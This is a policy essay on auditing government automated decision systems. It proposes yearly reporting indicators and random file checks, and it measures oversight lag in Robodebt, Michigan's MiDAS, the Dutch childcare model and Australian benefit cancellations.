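The German state of Thuringia already publishes something close to a yearly statistical return for its tax offices. According to the Thüringer Finanzministerium's *Bilanz der Thüringer Finanzämter 2025*, software alone handled 202,156 tax assessments for employees in 2025 and 31,230 for people such as business owners and landlords. The ministry gives the rates as about 38% and 12%, but the case totals in the same report imply 37% and 11%, so it probably used a slightly different base. Even this small discrepancy could hide a year's growth or make growth appear where there was none. The report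 also covers processing times, objections, court cases and staffing.

California's experience is less encouraging. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Report* (2026) explains that a 2023 law requires the department to compile a yearly inventory of high-risk automated decision systems. The news site CalMatters (2025) reported that nearly 200 state bodies declared none in the first round, although California used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would reoffend. The next report included systems the state had failed to report the year before, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

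California's law covers systems that assist or replace "human discretionary decisions" with serious effects, which an agency could read as excluding software that applies a fixed rule. The law also exempts the courts and the University of California, according to LAist, although two county court systems have begun testing an AI tool that drafts orders. Agencies would have less room for interpretation if they had to report the number of decisions in every process, including zeros, rather than whether they had any risky systems.

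A return could carry five indicators.

| Indicator | Source | Cost | How an agency could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions by form of automation | Case-system logs | Low, once the categories are in place | Add a click by an official who reads nothing |
| Stakes-weighted share | The same logs, with a code for the outcome | Low | Label cuts as "adjustments" |
| Influence of recommendations | A test that hides some of them | High | Test the most independent office |
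| Reversals on appeal | Review bodies, tribunals and courts | Low | Settle weak cases before a ruling |
| Staff able to do the work by hand | A yearly exercise without the software | Moderate | Choose easy files or the best staff |

**Form of automation.** The return would need at least four categories of decision: software decides alone, an official issues a result they can't change, an official decides after seeing a recommendation, or an official decides without one. The agency should separately report how many files software selected for a check, since a selected file can end up in any category. With the four categories, Australian aged care would no longer look like a system in which officials decide. With the separate count, the Dutch benefits agency would have had to report how many applications its model selected.

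**Influence.** An assistant that only summarises files gives no recommendation to hide, but *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers another method. It analysed a large number of real conversations with AI assistants for signs that people were handing over their judgement. In some, users appeared to follow complete scripts for personal decisions word for word. An agency that kept its staff's conversations could look for officials who paste a generated assessment into a decision unchanged. Staff would have to know about the monitoring, and some would probably switch to a private account the agency can't see.

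The reversal rate on appeal depends on which cases it includes. Thuringia's tax court closed 1,235 cases in 2025. It ruled for the tax office in 217 and at least partly for the taxpayer in 55, which is 20% of the rulings but only 4% of all closed cases. Taxpayers withdrew another 458, and the two sides settled 505. A return should list settlements separately, because an agency that expects to lose can settle to avoid a reversal.

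Thuringia's figures also don't separate objections to automated assessments from objections to assessments made by officials, so nobody can tell from them whether people challenge the automated ones more often. The total can rise for reasons unrelated to software. In 2025, almost 15,500 of the 101,755 new objections were to a property tax reform, mostly on constitutional grounds.

Some faults never produce many appeals. Few people, for example, recalculate their own church tax deduction. ORH's *Sonderausgabenabzug der Kirchensteuer* (2025), a report by Bavaria's audit office, found that tax offices had issued millions of assessments with the wrong deduction, more often to the taxpayer's disadvantage. The offices had all the data they needed to calculate it correctly, and the ministry had known about the problem since at least 2011.

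A draft report on AI in regulatory enforcement by ACUS (2024), a US federal body that studies how agencies work, urges looking beyond narrow risk assessments to what an agency gives up as it relies more on AI. Expertise is one such loss. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how people learn when AI can give them good answers. In the model, people's own learning also maintains a stock of general knowledge that everyone uses. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, very accurate AI agents can do more harm than good in this model because people stop making the effort to learn. The result is theoretical and doesn't draw on data from government offices, but it suggests that an agency should watch its staff's skills most closely when its software works well.

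Few agencies could go back to making every decision by hand. If a routine decision took half an hour, making the invented agency's 810,000 automated decisions by hand would take about 250 full-time staff a year. Its 10,000 automated adverse decisions, at two hours each, would take about 12. An agency could reasonably aim to remain able to make the adverse decisions by hand, and show each year that enough of its staff can still do so correctly.

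### Checking files at random

None of these indicators can show whether unchallenged decisions were right. Checking that requires picking files at random and deciding them again. German tax law already requires a version of this. Where software screens returns for risk, officials must fully examine a random selection, including the parts the software did not flag.

*Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by Rhineland-Palatinate's audit office (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz), examines how well this worked in that state. The auditors went through 488 randomly selected assessments and found faults in how officials had handled 60% of them. This figure includes failures to look into a claim properly, so it is not an error rate. Officials had checked these files no more thoroughly than ordinary ones, and had tried to establish the facts in only one in five. The working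 groups that adjust the risk filters nationwide relied mostly on such random checks, so careless checking in one tax office could weaken the filters everywhere. The state's tax administration replied that officials had handled most of the files before new training, and that the results were already improving.

Bavaria had similar trouble, according to ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025). The auditors wanted better checks, but the finance ministry decided against special quality teams, arguing that there was no evidence from across the states that they helped. The auditors replied that only one state had such teams, so the states could not be compared. The ministry eventually reported that it had covered the subject in training, and the auditors largely accepted this.

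Rhineland-Palatinate's quota for random checks was 3% and later 2%, which is about 26,000 of its 1.3 million yearly tax assessments. 1,000 thorough checks would measure accuracy better than 26,000 superficial ones. But the tax administration also intends random checks to deter false returns, and the larger number is useful for that.

A small sample has to concentrate on the decisions that matter. In the invented agency, only 10,000 of a million decisions are both adverse and fully automated, so a simple random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. The agency could instead draw 250 files from each of four groups: routine decisions by software, routine decisions by officials, adverse decisions by software and adverse decisions by officials. If 15 of the 250 automated adverse decisions were wrong, the sample's error rate would be 6%. The true rate would probably be between 4% and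 10%, or roughly 400 to 1,000 wrong decisions a year.

The reviewers should work from the original evidence without seeing the earlier result, so that they don't simply agree with it. They should also come from another organisation, or at least another office, because officials have little reason to look hard for their own agency's mistakes.

### Is the reporting burden worth it?

At two hours a file, the 1,000 checks would take one full-time employee slightly more than a year, which an agency making a million decisions can afford. The counts cost little once the case system records the right categories, although changing an old system could be expensive. The influence test is the hardest to justify every year, so an agency could run it every three years, and only where a recommendation can lead to an adverse decision.

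If 100 small towns use the same product, its supplier could produce the counts for all of them, and each town could check its own row. Das and Guha suggest that AI registers combine a short common core, such as a system identifier and the date of the last update, with extra modules on subjects such as risk and human involvement. The same design would suit a return. Every public body would fill in the core, and only those making many adverse decisions would complete the rest. Auditors could then look for missing systems by comparing the return with purchasing records or the index of legal powers, and use capture-recapture where the lists are good enough.

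For large agencies the return is probably worth the cost, because some of the worst failures, such as Robodebt with its sudden jump in volume, would have stood out in it. But Robodebt continued for years after the first public warnings, so a return would need to have consequences. Parliament could require an agency to explain itself publicly, and seek approval to continue, once the automated share of its adverse decisions had risen five percentage points above the level parliament last approved. A yearly limit would not be enough, because an agency could add four points every year without ever reaching it.

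## How long does oversight take to catch up?

A yearly return could bring a fault to light sooner, but an agency may still take years to act on it. Oversight lag is the time between a system's first use, or first fault, and its independent examination, correction and redress. An agency that never noticed a fault needs a different remedy from one that knew and carried on, so it helps to divide the lag into four intervals:

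- Detection: from the first use or fault to the first documented warning
- Response: from that warning until the agency halts the practice
- Confirmation: from the halt to an independent finding that the practice was wrong
- Redress: from that finding until the agency first offers repayment or compensation to the people affected

A warning counts here only if someone questioned the method itself. A claimant's appeal against their own debt doesn't count, because agencies receive thousands of those and many concern a mistake in a single file.

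### Four failures, dated

The intervals in this table are in months.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare model | Australian benefit cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use or fault | 2015 | October 2013 | April 2013 | April 2022 |
| First documented warning | Late 2014 | By August 2015 | 2013 | September 2023 |
| Who gave it | Government lawyers | Agency staff | Deputy national ombudsman | Outside lawyers |
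| Halt | November 2019 | About August 2015 | November 2019 | July 2024 |
| Independent finding | November 2019 | November 2015 | July 2020 | August 2025 |
| First general redress | May 2020 | By 2017 | No separate date | June 2025 |
| Detection | Below 0 | 22 at most | 8 at most | 17 |
| Response | About 60 | Unknown | 71 to 79 | 10 |
| Confirmation | 0 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Redress | 6 | 25 at most | Unknown | −2 |
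| First use or fault to finding | 47 to 58 | 25 | 87 | 40 |

In Robodebt and the Dutch case, nearly all the time passed after the first warning. Robodebt's detection time is negative because government lawyers doubted the method before the scheme began. By contrast, after the law changed in April 2022, 17 months passed before anyone told the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) that the benefit cancellations might be unlawful. DEWR halted them 10 months later, 27 months after the law changed.

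Michigan's response time is unknown because the surviving evidence does not show when the agency lawyer who opposed the fraud rules advised against them. If he did so before the launch, Michigan also had its warning from the start and took at least 22 months to act on it.

The choice of dates affects these figures considerably. For Robodebt, the table uses the Federal Court's declaration as the independent finding. Using the tribunal ruling of March 2017 instead would change confirmation from zero to minus 32 months, and using the Royal Commission would change it to 44 months. The tribunal ruled first, but the department applied its ruling to only one person.

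Redress looks quick partly because the interval ends at the first offer. In Australia, the second Robodebt settlement came 79 months after the Federal Court's declaration. In Michigan, a judge approved the $20 million settlement 98 months after the federal finding. For the Australian benefit cancellations, the interval is negative because DEWR contacted the people affected two months before the Ombudsman reported. The Commonwealth Ombudsman says that by 1 December 2025, 604 people had received A$872,963.80, or about A$1,445 each. The Dutch compensation scheme covers the wider scandal, so it has no separate redress date for people the model selected.

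### Who raised the alarm?

Lawyers or officials gave the first warning in three of the four cases, and an ombudsman gave it in the Netherlands. None of the first warnings came from an audit office. Michigan's Auditor General reported on the fraud cases about six months after the agency turned off the automated decisions.

Claimants, campaigners and journalists usually acted later but often had more effect. Welfare groups and newspapers made Robodebt's errors public two years after the lawyers' advice, and two claimants' court cases ended the scheme. In the Netherlands, complaints from a nursery and a childminding agency reached the data protection authority, which made the formal finding. The benefit cancellations are the exception, because Australia's main welfare umbrella group went to the Ombudsman with its concerns only in December 2024, five months after the halt.

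People inside the agency gave early warnings because they could see the rules, but these warnings were easy to ignore because nobody outside knew about them.

### Where 40 months went

*Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* gives a chronology detailed enough to divide the Australian cancellations further. The end date, 6 August 2025, comes from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's media release *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025).

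| Period | Months | State of affairs |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 to September 2023 | 17 | Nobody had noticed the fault |
| September 2023 to March 2024 | 6 | DEWR asked for legal advice and waited for a draft |
| March to July 2024 | 4 | DEWR had the draft, but cancellations continued |
| July to November 2024 | 5 | DEWR had halted cancellations but not told the Ombudsman |
| November 2024 to February 2025 | 2 | The Ombudsman knew but had not announced an investigation |
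| February to August 2025 | 6 | The Ombudsman investigated |

DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped in September 2023, but concluded that it should have acted without delay once it had the draft advice in March. The system made 985 unlawful cancellations in 27 months, or about 36 a month. If the pace was steady, roughly 360 came after the first warning, including between 110 and 150 after the draft advice.

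DEWR also made no public announcement when it halted the cancellations in July 2024, and its head first explained the halt to a Senate committee the following February. Earlier that month, Services Australia had sent a letter warning that one more failure could end the recipient's payment, even though the government had stopped making such cancellations seven months before.

Fixing the fault is taking longer than the fault lasted. Duggan (2026), DEWR's new head, expects these cancellations to resume in the first quarter of 2027, at least 30 months after the halt, according to *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. On 26 October 2026, DEWR restarted a different kind of cancellation, for people who don't get back in touch within four weeks. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that advocates object because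 the government has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions. DEWR replies that it has changed its software and trained its staff. In October 2026, it also began inviting people, in batches, to claim compensation for wrongful cancellations (DEWR, 2026).

### The faults nobody has found

In the four cases, an independent finding came an average of a little over four years after first use or fault. That average is probably too low for serious faults in general, because the lag can be measured only once a fault is discovered.

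Suppose ten benefit systems each develop a serious fault in January 2017. By January 2027, auditors have found six of the faults, after 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 and 60 months. Those six lags average 30 months. But the other four faults have already gone undetected for 120 months, so the average for all ten will be at least 66 months.

The same problem can produce a false trend. If auditors had found a fault by December 2026, they took at most 24 months if it began in December 2024, but could have taken 12 years if it began in 2014. A chart of known lags by starting year would therefore slope downwards even if agencies had not become any quicker.

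There is also a bias in the other direction, because inquiries cover large failures and few outsiders hear of a fault that staff corrected within a week. Including those small faults could well bring the average below four years. Among faults that last long enough to harm many people, though, the undiscovered ones probably distort the average more.

Some faults go unnoticed for years. From July 2018, a programming error in the Australian job-seeker system put people in the penalty zone before an official had finished assessing whether they could meet their requirements. DEWR found the error in May 2024, after 70 months, and fixed it the next month. It had affected 88 people, too few to attract much attention. The errors in the Dutch probation tool lasted about seven years, until inspectors read the code.

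Auditors could reduce the bias by choosing systems at random and working out when each fault they find began. They would then know the age of faults that had not yet led to a complaint.

### From a finding to a rule

A second lag is the time between a finding and a rule that might prevent the same failure elsewhere. The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a legal framework and a monitoring body in July 2023, but Australia still had neither by December 2026, about 41 months later.

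The government opened a public consultation 16 months after the recommendation. It received 41 submissions and 20 survey responses, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Of the 20 survey respondents, 18 thought it very important that people can ask for a review of an automated decision. In August 2025 the department was still considering the responses. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the government listed the framework among its AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge of developing it.

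Permission to automate can move much faster. The disability insurance bill of 2026 became law about three months after the government introduced it.

On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill that would create the missing framework. It would require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let officials override the software in high-risk cases, and give people a fast review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would also set up a public register under the Ombudsman's supervision, according to an article on her website (Kate Chaney MP, 2026).

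Chaney told parliament that the government had accepted both of the Royal Commission's recommendations and implemented neither, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The House began its second reading of the bill the day she introduced it, and OPAX's legislation-tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), records no vote as of that date. A bill from an independent has little chance of passing the House without government support. This one may more realistically give the Attorney-General a finished draft to accept or improve.

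From 10 December 2026, a narrower Australian rule will require federal agencies and larger companies to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that software makes using personal information. The rule also covers software that recommends a decision to an official, if its output is "substantially and directly related" to that decision. This test is broader than the one most inventories use, and it includes simple rule-based software as well as AI. But OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), a consultation document from the information commissioner's office, acknowledges that the rule gives people no right to contest a decision and no individual notice. Western Australia went further in July 2026 by requiring public bodies to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain how the automation works if asked,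 and let people request human intervention.

### Europe's postponed register

The EU's AI Act requires public bodies to register their use of most high-risk AI systems in an EU database before they start using them. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets public benefits. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted a regulation that postpones the rules defining these systems, and the main duties attached to them, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

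In practice, the duty to register high-risk systems probably starts in December 2027 as well. The regulation doesn't postpone the registration article itself, but a public body can hardly register a system as high-risk before the definition of high-risk applies.

A high-risk system already in service when the rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The grace period also covers later copies of the same type and model, so a town could install a product in 2029 that another town had bought in 2026, and both would have until August 2030 to comply.

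The Act would have applied to few of the failures in the first table, because its definition of AI mostly leaves out rules written by people, and only the Dutch model learned from data.

Britain's lag was shorter, although its rule is weaker. Its transparency standard started to become mandatory 28 months after launch, and the deadline for departments to publish records of tools they had already identified came 49 months after launch.

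| Rule | Starting point | Takes effect | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian legal framework | Recommendation, July 2023 | No date | 41 so far |
| British transparency standard | Voluntary launch, November 2021 | March 2024, in stages | 28 |
| EU rules for new high-risk systems | AI Act, June 2024 | December 2027 | 42 |
| EU rules for older public systems | AI Act, June 2024 | August 2030 | 74 |

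The table can't rank the three governments by speed because their starting points differ. Britain's mandate needed no legislation, while the EU had to agree on a law before the period measured here began.

### Why does it take so long?

Agencies often have no duty to report a fault they have found. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have reported the cancellations when it halted them in July 2024, instead of nearly five months later. A duty to report at that point might have brought the finding forward by the same amount. If the duty had begun with the lawyers' warning, DEWR would have had to tell the Ombudsman 14 months earlier, while the system was still cancelling benefits. EU privacy law already gives organisations 72 hours to report a serious leak of personal data, so a deadline for reporting a possibly unlawful automated rule would not be unusual.

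A shortage of technical staff probably explains why auditors examine so few systems. It may also delay new rules, since the EU blamed its postponement partly on late technical standards and on countries that had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. But it doesn't explain the delays in the two Australian cases, because nobody needed to read code to see what was wrong with Robodebt or the cancellations.

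Overseers also rely heavily on complaints. Chaney argues that governments "shouldn't wait for public complaints before checking a computer's homework". The cancellations support her argument, because people whose benefits stopped could not know that an official should first have considered whether to stop them.

In Robodebt, withheld information did more damage than any shortage of staff or complaints. Officials misled the Ombudsman, and the government kept averaging incomes for 31 months after the Ombudsman reported. Better access to documents would help more than a duty to notify, because officials willing to mislead an investigator may also ignore that duty.

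### Is delay the price of due process?

Agencies can reply that some of this time is necessary. A department should not stop applying an Act of Parliament because one lawyer has doubts. An ombudsman should hear an agency's side before accusing it of breaking the law, especially when its officials are accused of misconduct.

Giving agencies time to respond appears to account for little of the lag. In the cancellations case, DEWR and Services Australia received the Ombudsman's draft report on 30 June 2025 and had until 21 July to respond, which was three weeks out of 40 months.

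Legal advice took longer, but DEWR didn't need to wait for it before halting the cancellations. It stopped them in July 2024, two months before its lawyers delivered their final advice, and could have done so earlier on the same basis. A temporary halt would also have been cheap, at roughly A$52,000 a month (about 36 cancellations at an average loss of A$1,445), even if every cancellation had turned out to be lawful. That estimate ignores any effect on whether other job seekers met their requirements.

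Halting an entire benefits system could leave people without money during a legal dispute. An agency can often avoid this by suspending only the penalties or debts and continuing to pay benefits.

Taking time over new rules is easier to justify, since a badly drafted framework could burden hundreds of harmless systems, but waiting for one framework can delay another. The 2022 law that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's head to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a set of safeguards for job seekers who use online services. DEWR had a draft by 2023 but delayed it to make it consistent with the government-wide framework that the Royal Commission had recommended. It consulted on a draft in September 2026 and still has no final version, more than four and a half years after parliament required one. The Ombudsman thought DEWR could have issued the safeguards and revised them later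 if the two frameworks conflicted.
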